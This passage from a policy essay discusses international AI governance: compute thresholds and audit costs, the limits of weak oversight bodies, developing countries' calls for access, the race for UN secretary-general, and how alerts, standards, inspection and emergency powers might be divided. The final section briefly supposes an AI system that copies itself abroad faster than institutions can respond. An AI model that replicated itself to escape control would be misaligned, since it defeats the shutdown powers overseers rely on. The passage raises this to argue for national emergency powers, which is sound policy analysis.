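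Some observers suspect that leading AI companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion column, takes this suspicion seriously but argues that the case for regulation doesn't depend on the companies' motives. A high compute threshold would protect small firms at first. A 10^26 FLOP run takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and a company that can pay this can also pay for an audit. But if governments lower the threshold as algorithms improve, the rules will cover runs that cost about $14 million (10^25 FLOP) or $1.4 million (10^24 FLOP). The danger to small firms is minor now but will grow, and governments may eventually have to pay for some of the audits.

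A weak body could do harm by making people believe somebody is in charge. UN experts began discussing security in cyberspace in 2004 and had written 11 norms for states by 2015. The Indian Express notes that the norms are still voluntary and that attacks on critical infrastructure continue. An AI body without access to laboratories could truthfully report that it had found no violations, even though it had no way of finding any. To avoid misleading people, it should publish what it asked to see and who refused. An ineffective body can also make a better one harder to create, because governments can claim they have already dealt with the problem.

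### What developing countries want

In 2024 the UN's advisers found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of the main international AI initiatives. Stauffacher argues that most of the world will reject limits that look like rich countries "pulling up the ladder". He wants one agreement to cover both limits on AI and access to it, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear technology. He also warns that many developing countries think the nuclear powers never properly delivered the peaceful technology they had promised, so any money for AI should come early.

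Access would include shared regional computing centres and help adapting existing models to local languages. There is a security reason for this as well as an economic one. Stauffacher reports that strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

His suggestion that development banks pay for open models could conflict with the binding core, because nobody can recall a published model. The difference in scale makes this manageable for now. The larger version of Apertus, his example of an open model from Switzerland, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixteenth of his lower threshold. Banks could pay for many models of that size without publishing anything near the frontier, although better algorithms will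 narrow the gap.

Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told Stokel-Walker that local organisations are often the first to hear from people whom AI has harmed. An incident system that accepted reports only from governments and companies would miss much of what these organisations know.

### The next secretary-general

António Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and by 4 December the Security Council had not chosen his successor. In its tenth straw poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led with 11 votes in favour and four against. Two of the votes against her came from permanent members, any of which can block a candidate. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes in favour and five against, only one of them from a permanent member. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline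 nears* reports that some diplomats expect a caretaker if the deadlock continues.

The records of the candidates for UN Secretary-General only hint at what they would do about AI. Grynspan's agency warned in 2025 that a few countries and companies could take most of AI's benefits, so she might put access first. Rafael Grossi runs the IAEA, the model for many proposed AI institutions, but eight of the 15 Security Council members opposed him, including three permanent members. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, withdrew on 21 September, according to Republic World's *Process To Elect the 10th UN Secretary-General on* (2026). *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that, as UN human rights chief in 2021, she led work on a report that called for moratoriums on AI systems posing a high risk to human rights.

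The Security Council votes on candidates for secretary-general by secret ballot, so nobody outside the council can tell whether AI affected the votes. The choice matters most for the UN's power to bring governments together. A secretary-general who favoured an AI agency could propose one and find allies for it, but couldn't make the United States or China join. Any candidate who promised to inspect those countries' laboratories would also risk a veto.

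### Evidence, alerts, standards, inspection and emergencies

The UN scientific panel is the best body to summarise evidence for all governments, and the safety institutes are best at producing it. This judgement is fairly firm because both already exist and neither needs a treaty for this work. How much the panel and the institutes can learn depends on politics, because companies and their home governments control access to unreleased models.

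Incident alerts could begin with the institutes too, using the common reporting format the OECD published in 2025. The OECD also tracks incidents through news reports, which helps researchers but comes too late to warn anyone. WHO rules offer a better model for alerts. Governments must report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and the WHO can use unofficial reports to ask a government what is happening. An AI alert body would also need the power to make inquiries based on unofficial reports, since a developer or its government may stay silent. Regroup Playbook recommends aviation's practice of protecting honest reports from use in court. That would encourage companies to report, though victims may lose evidence they need to claim damages.

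There is a firm case for starting alerts now, but it is less clear which body should host them permanently. The UN would include the most countries, while a separate US–China line could carry warnings that neither government would share with everyone. Both channels should use the same format. Membership remains a weak point because countries can leave, as the United States left the WHO in January 2026.

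The institutes should design the tests, and ISO and IEC should turn the reliable ones into formal standards. Regroup Playbook points out that auditors want to check models against a globally recognised benchmark that doesn't yet exist. An ISO standard typically takes about three years to write, so it should describe how to run a test and leave the danger thresholds to a body that can change them faster. This division of labour makes sense however relations between the US and China develop, but it doesn't oblige companies to use the standards.

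Inspection depends on politics more than any other task does. If the two powers agreed to it, they would probably begin by checking each other through a joint body, because each would want to control who saw its secrets. A new agency could take over routine inspections as more states joined, which would give other countries some assurance that the two powers were not overlooking each other's violations. The agency would be better in the long run, but if it were created first, without the two powers, it would have almost nothing to inspect. Advance notice of large training runs, which The Indian Express recommends, would be a more modest start.

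Emergency decisions should stay with national governments. A system that copies itself abroad could spread before an international body could meet, and only national authorities can order a company or data centre to shut down. They need that power in law before an emergency, and a duty officer whom other governments can reach at any hour. This judgement is firm, because even a well-run world agency would have to rely on local police and engineers. The Security Council could later put pressure on a state that refused to act, unless a permanent member used its veto.
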